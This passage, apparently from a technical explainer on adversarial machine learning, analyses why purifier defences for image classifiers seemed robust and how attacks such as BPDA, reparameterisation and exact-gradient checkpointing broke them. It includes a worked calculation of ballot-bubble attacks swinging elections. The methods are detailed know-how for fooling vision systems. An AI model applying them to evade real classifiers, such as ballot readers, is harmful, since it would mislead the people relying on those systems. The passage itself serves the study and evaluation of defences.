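| 16/255 | 100% | 99.5% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 92.1% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 64/255 | 100% | 50.0% | 64.5% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 100% | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |

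The cross-entropy columns cannot be right for large budgets. A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the image with any other, including a clear example of the opposite class, so true robust accuracy must be zero at that budget. The network trained with ambiguous marks also appears more robust at 16/255 than at 4/255, even though the larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does.

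A vanished gradient does not always hide a weakness at the budget that matters. For the network trained on clear bubbles, attacks using the logit loss also failed at 4/255 and 8/255, so the cross-entropy result may have been right by luck at those budgets. For a linear classifier and a vision transformer called CaiT, the two losses gave almost the same results at every budget. But training on clear bubbles also made the network much worse at reading ambiguous marks, which a real machine has to handle, and the version that could read them better had no robustness at even the smallest budget. Mahmood and colleagues calculate that even an attack that works on one bubble in ten could change the winner of a race with a two-point margin where 12% of voters leave the contest blank.

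## Purifiers that run a long computation before the classifier

Saturation makes the gradient vanish inside the classifier, and putting a long computation in front of the classifier can have a similar effect. A purifier is a function g meant to remove any adversarial change from an image x before the classifier f processes it, so that the whole system computes f(g(x)). PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, the two defences that Athalye and colleagues classified as relying on exploding and vanishing gradients, are purifiers. Each searches for a clean-looking image close to the input, which takes hundreds or thousands of steps. Newer purifiers use diffusion models. An attacker who wants the exact input gradient of the whole system has to differentiate through every step of the purifier.

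### A loop is a very deep network

Suppose the purifier starts from the input, u₀ = x, and applies the same function s repeatedly, so that u_(k+1) = s(u_k), until it outputs u_N. Writing out the N copies of s one after another, which programmers call unrolling the loop, gives an ordinary feed-forward network. If s is itself a ten-layer network and the loop runs 200 times, the unrolled network has 2,000 layers. By the chain rule, its derivative is a product with one factor per step:

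dg/dx = s′(u_(N−1)) · … · s′(u_1) · s′(u_0)

Suppose u is a single number and N is 200. If every step has a slope of 0.9, the product of the slopes is 0.9^200, or about 7 × 10^(−10). Raising every slope to 1.1 increases the product to about 2 × 10^8, which is more than 10^17 times as large.

At each of 200 steps, a toy purifier moves its input a tenth of the way towards the nearest multiple of 0.1, so each step has a slope of 0.9. An input of 0.37 goes to 0.373, then to 0.3757, and after 200 steps it is indistinguishable from 0.4. The purifier's output u then goes to a gently sloping classifier, sigmoid(10(u − 0.35)), which chooses class 1 when u is above 0.35. The attacker starts at x = 0, whose true class is 0, and may change x by up to 0.5. The purifier sends inputs between 0.35 and 0.45 to 0.4, and inputs between 0.45 and 0.5 to 0.5, so the system misclassifies every allowed input above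 0.35. The purifier multiplies the input gradient by 0.9^200, or about 7 × 10^(−10), but it removes no adversarial examples, because the classifier would misclassify the same inputs without it.

FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so that factor alone would not stop them. But with 1,000 steps it falls to about 2 × 10^(−46), which rounds to zero in single precision. Random restarts made PGD work on the steep sigmoid because the gradient was usable near the boundary. Here the gradient is zero wherever the attack starts, so a restart helps only if it lands above 0.35 by chance.

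For an image, each step contributes a matrix instead of a number, and the matrix can shrink some directions more than others. If each step multiplies one direction by 0.9 and another by 0.8, then after 200 steps the first is more than 10^10 times larger than the second. Single precision keeps about seven significant digits, so when the software adds the two contributions to a pixel's derivative, the smaller one is lost.

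### When the product explodes

A slope of 1.1 at each step can defeat an attack. After about 930 steps, the product of the slopes exceeds the largest single-precision number, and the software records it as infinity. Subtracting one infinity from another gives "not a number", a value with no sign, which spreads to everything computed from it.

With 200 steps the product is only 2 × 10^8, which the software can store, but the gradient is then accurate only over a tiny step, as it was at the steep sigmoid's class boundary. If the output is a probability, it can change by at most 1, so a slope of 2 × 10^8 can continue for a distance of at most 5 × 10^(−9). A budget of 8/255 is about six million times longer.

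Such short-lived slopes are typical of chaotic systems, in which tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, trace the failure of gradients in such systems to the eigenvalues of each step's matrix of derivatives. Computing the gradient involves multiplying these matrices together, and the product tends to grow exponentially if the largest eigenvalue is typically above 1 in size, and shrinks if all are below 1. They measured the eigenvalues and the gradient on a simulated walking robot. With ordinary random weights in the robot's controller, many eigenvalues were larger than 1 and the gradient exploded as the simulation got longer. When they multiplied the same weights by 0.01, the eigenvalues stayed close to 1 and the gradient did not explode. Training the controller by differentiating through 400 simulation steps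 never produced a useful way of walking, despite an extensive search over training settings.

Metz and colleagues also give a one-dimensional example:

l(x) = 0.1 sin(xw/π) + (x/10)² + 0.1

This is a shallow bowl with ripples, and w sets how closely the ripples are packed. At w = 100 the slope of the ripples reaches 3.2, while the bowl's slope at x = 5 is only 0.1. Near x = 5, the sign of the exact derivative matches that of the bowl's slope only about 51% of the time. Comparing values of l at well-separated points still reveals the bowl. In their experiment, a gradient estimated from function values at randomly shifted points stayed equally reliable as w increased, while an average of exact derivatives became noisier.

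They do not discuss adversarial defences, and they differentiate with respect to a loop's parameters, not an image passing through it. The same product of derivatives appears in both cases, but applying their analysis to purifiers is still an inference. Their analysis also doesn't imply that every long loop is chaotic. In the experiment most like a purifier, they differentiated through many steps of an optimiser training a small network. Long runs gave a mixture of smooth and sharply curved regions, but they had chosen the direction they displayed from ten candidates to show the instability, and many random directions were flat and well behaved. *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (2024) adds that gradients explode in chaotic simulations because of the dynamics, not inaccurate computation, so more precise arithmetic would not prevent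 it.

By contrast, the exploding gradients that Athalye and colleagues found in stochastic activation pruning (SAP) did come from the arithmetic, through division by numbers very close to zero. SAP randomly drops neurons, with probabilities that depend on the size of their activations, and scales up the rest to compensate. Dividing by a tiny number can cause overflow in the backward pass even when the forward pass is fine. For p = 10^(−20), the value of 1/p is 10^20, which fits in single precision, but its derivative is −1/p² = −10^40, which does not. Because SAP is random, Athalye and colleagues also averaged the gradient over ten random draws at every step.

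Designs that explode the gradient on purpose seem to be very rare. None of the nine defences in that survey appears to have aimed for an exploding gradient, and Athalye and colleagues report seeing one only in SAP, where it was a side effect. Nine papers from a single conference are too few to rule out that someone has tried, but the idea has a drawback. Unless the large gradient is a numerical accident, it means that a tiny change to the input changes the output a great deal, which is the weakness a defender wants to remove.

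### PixelDefend

In *PixelDefend*, Song and colleagues (2017) started from the idea that adversarial examples are improbable images. They trained a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each colour value in an image from the values before it, row by row. The probability of the whole image is the product of the probabilities the network gives to the actual values. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples were systematically less probable than clean images, even though no value had changed by more than about 3% of its range. Song and colleagues concluded that classifiers fail on adversarial examples because the training data contains nothing like them, and that moving an image back towards the training data should help.

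Ideally, PixelDefend would find the most probable image within a distance ε_defend of the input, measured by the largest change to any value, but solving this exactly would take far too much computation. From most starting points, a standard gradient-based optimiser ended at an image less probable than the one it began with. PixelDefend therefore makes one greedy choice at a time.

PixelDefend begins at the top-left pixel. Suppose the red value there is 120 and ε_defend is 16, the setting for CIFAR-10, so the allowed values run from 104 to 136. The PixelCNN gives a probability to each of the 256 possible values, and PixelDefend picks the most probable of the 33 allowed ones. It then moves to the green value, and the PixelCNN's prediction for green takes the new red value into account. The procedure continues through every channel, column and row, and the finished image goes to an unmodified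 classifier. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the loop has 3,072 steps, each requiring a prediction from a deep network.

With an ordinary ResNet classifier, PixelDefend lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 92% to 85%. Against the strongest of five attacks with a budget of 8 colour steps, it raised accuracy from 0% to 46%. PixelDefend reached 69% against these attacks when the classifier was trained on FGSM examples. But the attacks followed the gradient of the classifier without the purifier.

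Song and colleagues separately discussed attacks on the complete system and gave three reasons to think they would usually fail. The first was an experiment in which they unrolled a differentiable version of PixelDefend and ran an iterative form of FGSM on it. The network was so deep that its gradients vanished, and the attack returned the original images unchanged. It also took about ten hours to process 100 images. The second reason was that gradient methods had already struggled to find probable images. The third was that the PixelCNN and the classifier had been trained separately, so a change that makes an image more probable has little to do with one that makes the classifier fail. They presented these reasons as empirical evidence, not proof, and said they would release their code and looked forward to attacks from others.

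An attack that returns the original image, as FGSM did on the steep sigmoid, has not tested the defence. If each of PixelDefend's 3,072 steps multiplied the gradient by 0.9, the product along the longest path would be about 10^(−141), far too small for single precision. The real factors are unknown, and choosing the most probable value from a list has no useful derivative, so the gradient is arguably shattered as well as vanishing. A long running time isn't evidence of robustness. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. An attacker also doesn't have to solve the purifier's own search problem.

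The argument from separate training is the best of the three because it concerns whether adversarial examples exist, not how hard they are to compute. But it offers only a tendency, and an attacker needs just one change that both survives purification and fools the classifier. With 3,072 values to adjust, a weak correlation between those two aims leaves plenty of room to find one. Song and colleagues had themselves recognised the problem with small gradients in another defence, label smoothing, which they observed makes the gradient very small and protects only against plain FGSM.

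### Replacing the purifier on the backward pass

Athalye and colleagues got round PixelDefend without differentiating it. A purifier should change its input only slightly, so g(x) ≈ x. The function that returns x unchanged, the identity, has a derivative of exactly 1. They therefore ran the real purifier forwards but treated it as the identity when computing the gradient:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

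An attacker can use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to avoid differentiating through the purifier, however many steps it takes. In a PGD attack, the attacker purifies the current image, computes the gradient of the classifier's loss at the purified image, and uses that gradient to update the unpurified image. The attacker then projects the updated image back into the perturbation budget, purifies it, and repeats the process.

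With the identity in place of the purifier's derivative, one FGSM step succeeds against the toy purifier with 1,000 steps. The purifier leaves x = 0 unchanged, and the slope of the classifier's loss there is about 0.29. The slope is positive, so the attack moves x to 0.5. The purifier leaves this point unchanged too, and the classifier gives class 1 a probability of 82%. The purifier's true derivative was useless to the attack because the purifier is shaped like a staircase, and the derivative gives only the slope of a single tread. The identity works because it approximates the slope of the whole staircase.

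The identity is the simplest replacement, but BPDA works on any layer for which the attacker can find a similar function with a usable derivative. Thermometer encoding, another defence from the same conference, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, with more ones for brighter pixels. Each entry jumps from 0 to 1 at some brightness and is flat elsewhere. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp when they computed the gradient. On a CIFAR-10 network defended only by thermometer encoding, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, an attack by the encoding's designers reduced accuracy to 50% and BPDA reduced it to 0%. BPDA works both on thermometer encoding, which has no usable gradient, and on PixelDefend, whose gradient can be computed by unrolling a differentiable version of it.

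The forward pass has to use the real purifier. An attacker who substitutes the identity in both directions is attacking the bare classifier and hoping that the change survives purification. The attacks in Song and colleagues' main results did this, and Athalye and colleagues found it ineffective against PixelDefend. With the real purifier in the forward pass, the attacker can see at each step how much of the change is left. Each BPDA gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps, but the errors tend to average out.

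Against PixelDefend at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, which is the same 8 colour steps, BPDA reduced accuracy to 9%, compared with the claimed 46%. The two figures do not come from identical systems. Athalye and colleagues used a newer version of PixelCNN, for which a trained model was available, and a classifier with 95% accuracy on clean images instead of 92%. Neither difference seems likely to explain a gap of 37 percentage points. They also added PixelDefend to a classifier trained on PGD examples and found it no more robust than that classifier alone. This contradicts the earlier impression that purification and adversarial training strengthen each other, which came from attacks that ignored the purifier. (An attacker can also do without gradients entirely and only query the complete system.)

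### Defense-GAN

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, built their purifier from a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Its main part is a generator G, which turns a short list of random numbers z into an image. During training, a second network tries to tell the generator's images from real ones, and the generator learns to make this difficult. Once trained on clean digits, G should produce only images that look like clean digits. Defense-GAN looks for the generated image closest to the input:

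z* = the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖₂²

It then gives G(z*) to the classifier in place of x. If the generator can't reproduce adversarial changes, this should remove them.

The squared distance has many local minima, so Defense-GAN approximates the lowest one by running 200 steps of gradient descent on z from each of ten random starting points and keeping the closest result. In a test on MNIST with FGSM examples made on another model, accuracy rose from 79.6% with 25 steps to 93.3% with 400, then fell to 90.8% with 1,600. Samangouei and colleagues attribute the drop to long searches, which begin to reproduce the adversarial noise as well as the digit.

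Defense-GAN's developers claimed that its loop made it resistant to white-box attacks, because an attacker would have to unroll the loop and carry the gradient back through every step, which would take a prohibitive amount of computation for long loops. But they ran such attacks themselves through a 200-step loop, so that length was evidently feasible. On one MNIST classifier, accuracy under FGSM with a perturbation limit of 0.3 was 21.7% without the defence and 98.8% with it. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, accuracy was 14.1% without the defence and 98.9% with it.

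They also pointed out that with only 25 steps the same defended classifier had 94.7% accuracy under FGSM, and concluded that longer loops are more robust. But 25 steps give poorer reconstructions of clean images. On another of their classifiers, accuracy without an attack was 92.7% with 25 steps and 98.6% with 200. The improvement under attack may simply reflect better reconstructions.

Athalye and colleagues report that, in the original evaluation, the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the most vulnerable model only 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%. The attack looks for a small change but has no upper limit on its size, so a working version should succeed every time, for the same reason as in the ballot tests at a budget of 255/255. From these low success rates, they concluded that unrolling the gradient descent breaks the gradients.

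How it breaks them is less clear. In the toy purifier the input appears only at the start of the loop, but in Defense-GAN the image x enters at every step, because each step compares G(z) with x. Write the step as z_(k+1) = z_k − η ∇_z ‖G(z_k) − x‖₂², where η is the step size. Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives

dz_(k+1)/dx = (I − ηH_k) · dz_k/dx + 2ηJ_kᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, H_k holds the second derivatives of the squared distance with respect to z, and J_k holds the derivatives of G. The last term is the direct influence of x at that step. In one dimension, with a constant factor a in place of I − ηH_k and a constant b in place of the last term, 200 steps give a total of b(1 − a^200)/(1 − a). For a = 0.9 this is about 10b, which has not vanished at all. The influence of x on the first steps has died away, but its influence on the last few has not. For a = 1.1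 the total is about 2 × 10^9 · b.

A search that settles down smoothly should therefore have a usable gradient, and one that passes through regions where a is larger than 1 in size could have an exploding one. The factor a exceeds 1 wherever the squared distance curves downwards, which is common on a surface with many local minima. Defense-GAN also keeps only the best of ten searches, and its output can jump when a different one wins. Athalye and colleagues inferred the fault from the attack's poor results and do not report the size of the gradients, so the classification of Defense-GAN as an exploding or vanishing defence rests on a plausible guess. (For loops that reliably converge to one point, Metz and colleagues describe a third option, which computes the derivative from the end point without unrolling anything.)

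### Searching over the generator's input

The attacker can avoid the loop by choosing images that the purifier leaves alone. Suppose there is a differentiable function h for which g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. If the attacker considers only inputs of the form x′ = h(z), then

f(g(x′)) = f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))

and the purifier has dropped out of the calculation. Athalye and colleagues call this reparameterisation, because the attacker now adjusts z instead of the pixels.

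For Defense-GAN the obvious h is the generator itself. A perfect purifier returns the generated image closest to its input, and if the input is already a generated image, the closest one is that image. The attack therefore solves

minimise over z: ‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is low when the classifier makes a mistake and c sets how much this matters compared with staying close to x. By the chain rule, the gradient of the second term is c · J_Gᵀ ∇ℓ, where J_G holds the derivatives of the generator. It contains the generator once, whether the purifier takes 200 steps or 20,000. The attack starts from the z whose image is closest to x, which the attacker finds by gradient descent just as the defender does, but never has to differentiate that search.

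This attack succeeded on every image. The average ℓ2 change was about 2.1, 46% more than the 1.45 for a classifier with no defence. So even an ideal Defense-GAN would have adversarial examples, although they would be somewhat further from the original images. The generator had learned to produce images that look like one digit to a person but that the classifier labels as another.

But this result assumes a perfect purifier. The real Defense-GAN approximates the projection with a limited search, and when it receives G(z) it usually returns a slightly different image. That difference was often enough to undo the attack, so the examples did not work on the real defence.

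Athalye and colleagues therefore attacked the real system with BPDA, running the search on the forward pass and treating it as the identity function on the backward pass. The attack succeeded on 45% of images, leaving accuracy at 55%, with ℓ2 changes of up to about 4.0. In their conference slides, Athalye and colleagues listed Defense-GAN on MNIST as only partially broken and suggested it as a challenge for others.

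### Later attacks on Defense-GAN

BPDA was more effective against Defense-GAN on harder images. *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* (2022) reports that on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, Defense-GAN kept 85.2% accuracy under PGD but only 26.6% under BPDA.

*The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) studied a purifier almost identical to Defense-GAN, and a 2019 revision of the paper took up the challenge on MNIST. It first considers an unusually powerful attacker who looks for two generator inputs, z and z′, whose images are close together but are classified differently. Suppose a real image and its altered version are at most ε apart, and the purifier moves each of them by at most η. The two purified images are then at most 2η + ε apart. If no two generated images within that distance are classified differently,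 no attack on the purified system can succeed, however badly the purifier's search goes.

A pair of images that fools the classifier need not fool the complete system. On a set of celebrity faces, they found many pairs of generated images that a gender classifier labelled differently, but none of these pairs changed the complete system's answer. They too attributed this to imperfect projection.

To attack the real Defense-GAN, Jalal and colleagues had to start from a given test image and allow for the purifier's errors. They kept the search over z and the logit loss of Carlini and Wagner, but at each step they summed the loss over a hundred copies of G(z), each shifted by a fixed length in a random direction. If an image scores well, nearly all its neighbours are misclassified too. When the purifier returns one of these neighbours instead of G(z), the classifier still gets it wrong. Averaging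 over random variation is called expectation over transformation, and Athalye and colleagues had already used it against randomised defences.

The table compares the attacks on MNIST. The search settings are the number of gradient steps and random restarts in the purifier. The ℓ2 sizes are total lengths, whereas the papers give them divided by 784, the number of pixels in the image.

| Attack | Purifier | Search settings | ℓ2 change | Accuracy left |
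|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues, search over z | Idealised, perfect | None | 2.1 on average | 0% |
| Athalye and colleagues, BPDA | Real | 20,000 steps, 20 restarts | Up to 4.0 | 55% |
| Jalal and colleagues, search over z with random shifts | Real | 20,000 steps, 20 restarts | Up to 4.0 | 3% |
| Jalal and colleagues, search over z with random shifts | Real | 200 steps, 10 restarts | Up to 4.0 | 5% |

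According to Jalal and colleagues, the well-known 55% figure came from a purifier with a hundred times more steps than the published one. The published settings were slightly harder to attack. With only 200 steps, the purifier's output varies a lot from run to run, and they had to try six lengths of random shift for each image. This variation is randomness, not a vanishing gradient, and it accounts for much of the difficulty that remained once the attacker stopped differentiating the loop.

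A change of 4.0 is large for MNIST, almost three times the average change needed to fool the undefended classifier. Jalal and colleagues used budgets of 1.5 and 2.5 in the rest of their paper. Defense-GAN may therefore offer some protection against smaller changes, as the 46% increase for the perfect purifier also suggests. But the original paper claimed much more. It reported accuracy close to that on clean images in FGSM tests that allowed every pixel to change by 0.3, which can add up to an ℓ2 length of 8.4. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) treats Defense-GAN as broken and credits the attack by Jalal and colleagues.

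Jalal and colleagues then used their attack to improve the classifier instead of the purifier. They alternated ordinary training on PGD examples with short rounds on pairs of generated images that the classifier labelled differently. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, this raised accuracy under PGD to 96.3%, from 89.9% with PGD training alone. At a budget of 2.5, the new classifier still reached 95.2%, while the one trained only on PGD examples dropped to 76.1%. The small drop at a much larger budget could mean that the training worked very well, or that the new classifier's gradients made PGD less effective. The comparison used only PGD, with 40 or 100 steps, which is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

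## Diffusion purifiers and networks defined by a solver

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both search for a clean-looking image close to the input. A diffusion purifier adds random noise to mask the adversarial change, then runs a neural network many times to remove the noise. The computation is thousands of layers deep, so researchers have often blamed vanishing or exploding gradients when attacks on these purifiers failed. Later tests point mostly to other causes. Networks whose output is the solution of an equation raise a related problem, because a numerical solver computes the solution in many small steps.

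### Adding noise and removing it

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, the purifier that most later work attacks. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to generate images by removing noise a little at a time. DiffPure first mixes the input x with random noise e:

x_T = √ᾱ_T · x + √(1 − ᾱ_T) · e

T is the number of noising steps, and ᾱ_T falls from 1 towards 0 as T grows. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure uses 100 of the 1,000 steps that would turn the image into pure noise. With the usual schedule, ᾱ_100 is about 0.90 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 colour levels, whereas an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change each value by at most 8 levels.

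DiffPure then removes the noise one step at a time:

x_(t−1) = (1/√α_t) · ( x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · n(x_t, t) ) + σ_t z

Here n is the network's estimate of the noise in x_t, each α_t is a fixed number slightly below 1, ᾱ_t is the product of α_1 through α_t, and σ_t z is a small amount of fresh noise. After the last step, an ordinary classifier labels the result.

The defence depends on noise making an adversarial image almost indistinguishable from a clean one. More noise hides more of the attacker's change but also destroys more of the picture. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that raising T from 100 to 150 increased robust accuracy from 42.2% to 49.0% but reduced accuracy on clean images from 92.4% to 87.9%.

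### Memory, randomness and the gradient itself

Software normally differentiates a network by keeping the output of every layer in memory. The noise-estimating network has tens of layers and runs a hundred times, so storing all the outputs takes more memory than most graphics cards have. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, tried this on another iterative purifier with a single image and a 16 GB graphics card, and could not go beyond 150 steps. An attacker who runs out of memory gets no gradient at all, but a larger card or a better algorithm solves the problem.

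Randomness is a separate difficulty. DiffPure draws new noise on every run, so it may classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, and a gradient computed from one run is accurate only for that run. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that this randomness has raised concerns about gradient masking. Attackers counter this kind of masking by averaging the gradient over many runs.

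Neither extra memory nor averaging would help if the gradient of each run vanished or exploded. In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) list this as an obstacle along with memory use and randomness. They infer it from the depth of the computation, and their experiments measure attack success rates, not gradient size.

Depth alone doesn't settle the matter. Suppose each image is a single number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and the network estimates the noise perfectly. The slopes of the noising step and all the denoising steps then multiply out to

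dg/dx = ᾱ_T s² / (ᾱ_T s² + 1 − ᾱ_T)

For s = 0.5, roughly the spread of pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, the slope after 100 steps is 0.69. The earlier toy purifier, with a slope of 0.9 at every step, would have a slope of about 0.00003 after 100 steps. A diffusion step changes the image so little that its slope is very close to 1, so the product of a hundred such slopes can be moderate.

If s is only 0.01, the total slope is about 0.0009. A good purifier therefore suppresses changes in directions where clean data hardly vary and lets through changes in directions where they vary a lot. Real images aren't normally distributed and real networks make mistakes, so this calculation proves only that a long diffusion loop doesn't necessarily have a vanishing gradient.

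It also suggests why BPDA works much worse here than on PixelDefend. When computing gradients, BPDA replaces the purifier with the identity, which has a slope of 1 in every direction, so the attacker uses much of the perturbation budget on changes that the purifier will remove.

### The adjoint method

The DiffPure paper used the adjoint method to test its defence with full gradients while saving memory. This method treats denoising as a continuous process governed by a differential equation. It stores only the final image, then solves a second equation backwards, retracing the denoising path and accumulating the gradient along the way, so its memory use does not grow with the number of steps.

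The adjoint method gives the true gradient in exact arithmetic with infinitely small steps. A solver takes finite steps, so small errors in retracing the path can build up. Suppose each forward step shrinks a value by 10% and each backward step enlarges it by 10%. One step each way multiplies the value by 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, so after 100 steps each way, the retraced value is about 37% of the original. The attack then uses gradients from points that were not on the purifier's forward path.

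With this method, DiffPure appeared to keep 71.3% accuracy against attacks with a budget of 8/255 when paired with a large classifier, WideResNet-70-16. Lee and Kim (2023) suspected in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that the result depended on the solver. They could not fit the full computation into memory either, so they looked for a better approximation.

### The surrogate process

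A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. Lee and Kim therefore computed gradients by directly differentiating a shortened version of the purifier, which they called a surrogate process. Like BPDA, this replaces the purifier with something easier to differentiate, but the replacement still closely resembles the purifier.

Under PGD with gradients averaged over random runs, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.4% when the attack computed gradients with the adjoint method and 46.8% when it used the surrogate. GDMP, a related purifier that steers the denoising towards the original input, had a robust accuracy of 75.6% under BPDA and 24.1% with the surrogate. Steering towards the input presumably also preserves more of the adversarial change.

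Part of the earlier overestimate came from the choice of attack. DiffPure's original evaluation used AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard set of four attacks. With Lee and Kim's gradients, accuracy was 63.6% under AutoAttack, almost 17 percentage points higher than under PGD. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also used PGD, noting that AutoAttack's version for random defences had sometimes been less effective against diffusion purifiers than the ordinary version.

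### DiffAttack

Kang and colleagues tried to get round a vanishing gradient by giving the attack something to aim at inside the loop. A classification loss exists only at the very end, so its gradient has to travel back through every denoising step. They added a term that compares x_t, the noisy image at step t on the way up, with x′_t, the partly denoised image at the same step on the way down:

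loss = classification loss + λ · (weighted average over t of the distance between x_t and x′_t)

Increasing the new term pushes the denoised image away from the path back to the original. The term's gradient starts partway through the loop, so part of it passes back through only a few steps. Kang and colleagues found that the term worked best when they spread it evenly over all the steps.

They also introduced a segment-wise algorithm to save memory. It stores the image after each step, then rebuilds and differentiates one step at a time. They reported that, with both changes, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 71.3% under the adjoint attack to 45.3%, and from 70.6% to 46.9% on the smaller WideResNet-28-10 classifier.

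The new attack differs from the old one in several ways at once, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems that vanishing gradients had been protecting DiffPure. Du and colleagues report that the new attack's code still relied on the adjoint method for DiffPure. When they ran its adversarial images through the purifier again, accuracy was 55.5% with one purification per image and 61.6% with the classifier's output averaged over fifty purifications. An attack can look more successful than it is if it counts an image as broken the first time any random run misclassifies it.

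### Exact gradients by checkpointing

Checkpointing gives exact gradients without storing the whole computation. On the forward pass, the attacker saves only the image after each step and the random noise used there. On the backward pass, the attacker starts from the last step, recomputes it from the saved image and noise, and multiplies the gradient by that step's derivative. The attacker then discards the step's internal results and moves to the previous step. Only one step has to be fully in memory at a time, but every step runs twice. Du and colleagues checked that their version matched ordinary backpropagation to within about one part in a million.

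The attack still takes a lot of computation. Li and colleagues used 200 PGD steps and averaged the gradient over 20 random runs at each step. Each run took 100 denoising steps, so attacking one small photograph required 400,000 evaluations of the noise-estimating network.

The table shows DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Li and colleagues reported the results for the larger classifier, combining their own measurements with figures from earlier papers, apparently all for WideResNet-70-16. Du and colleagues reported the results for the smaller classifier, WideResNet-28-10, and averaged every gradient over 20 random runs.

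| How the attacker gets the gradient | Larger classifier | Smaller classifier, one purification | Smaller classifier, average of 50 purifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.4% | 80.4% | 86.1% |
| Adjoint method | 71.3% | 88.3% | 91.7% |
| DiffAttack | – | 55.5% | 61.6% |
| Surrogate process | 51.1% | 50.4% | 50.6% |
| Checkpointing, earlier attempt with fewer steps or random runs | 53.5% | – | – |
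| Checkpointing, thorough | 45.8% | 43.5% | 41.8% |

Du and colleagues tested the adjoint attack on far fewer images than the other attacks. Their surrogate test also started from lower clean accuracy, so the surrogate attack reduced accuracy by less than its row in the table suggests. Even so, the two research groups agree closely on every method except the adjoint one, and both found exact gradients the most effective. The adjoint method was also slower, taking 23 minutes per image on Du and colleagues' hardware, compared with 18 for exact gradients.

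Li and colleagues then doubled the number of random runs, which gave an accuracy of 45.6%, and separately doubled the number of PGD steps, which gave 46.2%. Both are within the margin of error of the original 45.8%, so PGD with exact gradients had apparently come close to the lowest accuracy it could reach.

### Did the gradient vanish?

The success of exact gradients suggests that they carry a usable direction, and two further experiments support this.

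If a long product of slopes were protecting DiffPure, a purifier with fewer steps should be easier to attack. Li and colleagues varied the number of denoising steps while keeping the amount of added noise fixed. They used DDIM, a sampler that adds no new noise while denoising and keeps clean accuracy above 91% even with a single step. Robust accuracy was 41.4% with one step, 42.2% with five, 41.0% with ten and 41.2% with a hundred. Going from one step to a hundred made the attack take about a hundred times more computation but did not improve robust accuracy.

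The other experiment tested DiffAttack's extra loss term with better gradients. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) rebuilt the attack on their own checkpointing code. If the ordinary gradient had vanished, a loss that starts inside the loop should have helped a great deal. Against DiffPure on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was exactly the same with and without the term when ten purified copies voted on the label. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the term weakened the attack by 9.4 percentage points for the one classifier they compared. It seemed to help against GDMP on CIFAR-10, but by only about six images in 256.

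Kassis and colleagues attribute DiffPure's robustness to faulty attack code and poor ways of counting successes, not to gradient masking. They found problems in every earlier checkpointing attack they inspected. In some, rounding could make the backward pass evaluate the noise-estimating network at slightly different times from the forward pass. Others averaged over too few random runs or ignored part of the computation. With one purification per image and only ten PGD steps, their corrected attack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 48.1%, compared with 62.1% in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*.

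They also offer a theorem, which they describe as proof that a gradient attack steers the noise-estimating network itself into generating adversarial images. But the network's weights don't change during the attack, and the theorem in effect shows only that differentiating the whole system accounts for every part of it. That is a good reason not to treat the purifier as a fixed filter, but only the measurements can show how often an attack will succeed.

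### How many purifications to count

Randomness affects the final score as well as the gradient. If an adversarial image fools DiffPure in 20% of runs, a test with a single run will usually record it as harmless. An attacker who can submit the image ten times and needs only one success has a 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, chance of succeeding. If the defender purifies ten copies and takes a majority vote, the chance that more than half are misclassified is less than 1%.

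Kassis and colleagues measured both extremes with WideResNet-70-16. DiffPure kept 17.2% accuracy when one failure in ten counted as a success for the attacker, and 39.5% under a majority vote. The gradients were the same in each case, so the difference of 22 percentage points has nothing to do with masking. Under BPDA, the corresponding figures were 32.8% and 72.3%. (A login system can block someone after a few attempts, but a spam filter usually can't, so which count is appropriate depends on the application.)

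Robust accuracy also varies between runs when each image is purified only once. In three repetitions on the same 60 images, Du and colleagues recorded 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3% with one purification per image. With fifty, the results ranged from 55.0% to 58.3%. Two papers can therefore report scores several points apart even when their attacks are equally good.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that averaging the gradient over all random runs can weaken an attack, so they concentrate on the purifications that are vulnerable. When Kassis and colleagues repeated this selective attack with their own gradients, it beat the plain average on DiffPure by three images in 256. On GDMP it did worse, leaving 25.4% accuracy under a majority vote, compared with 16.8% for the plain average. The selection may have helped mainly by compensating for bad gradients.

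### Purifiers with missing derivatives

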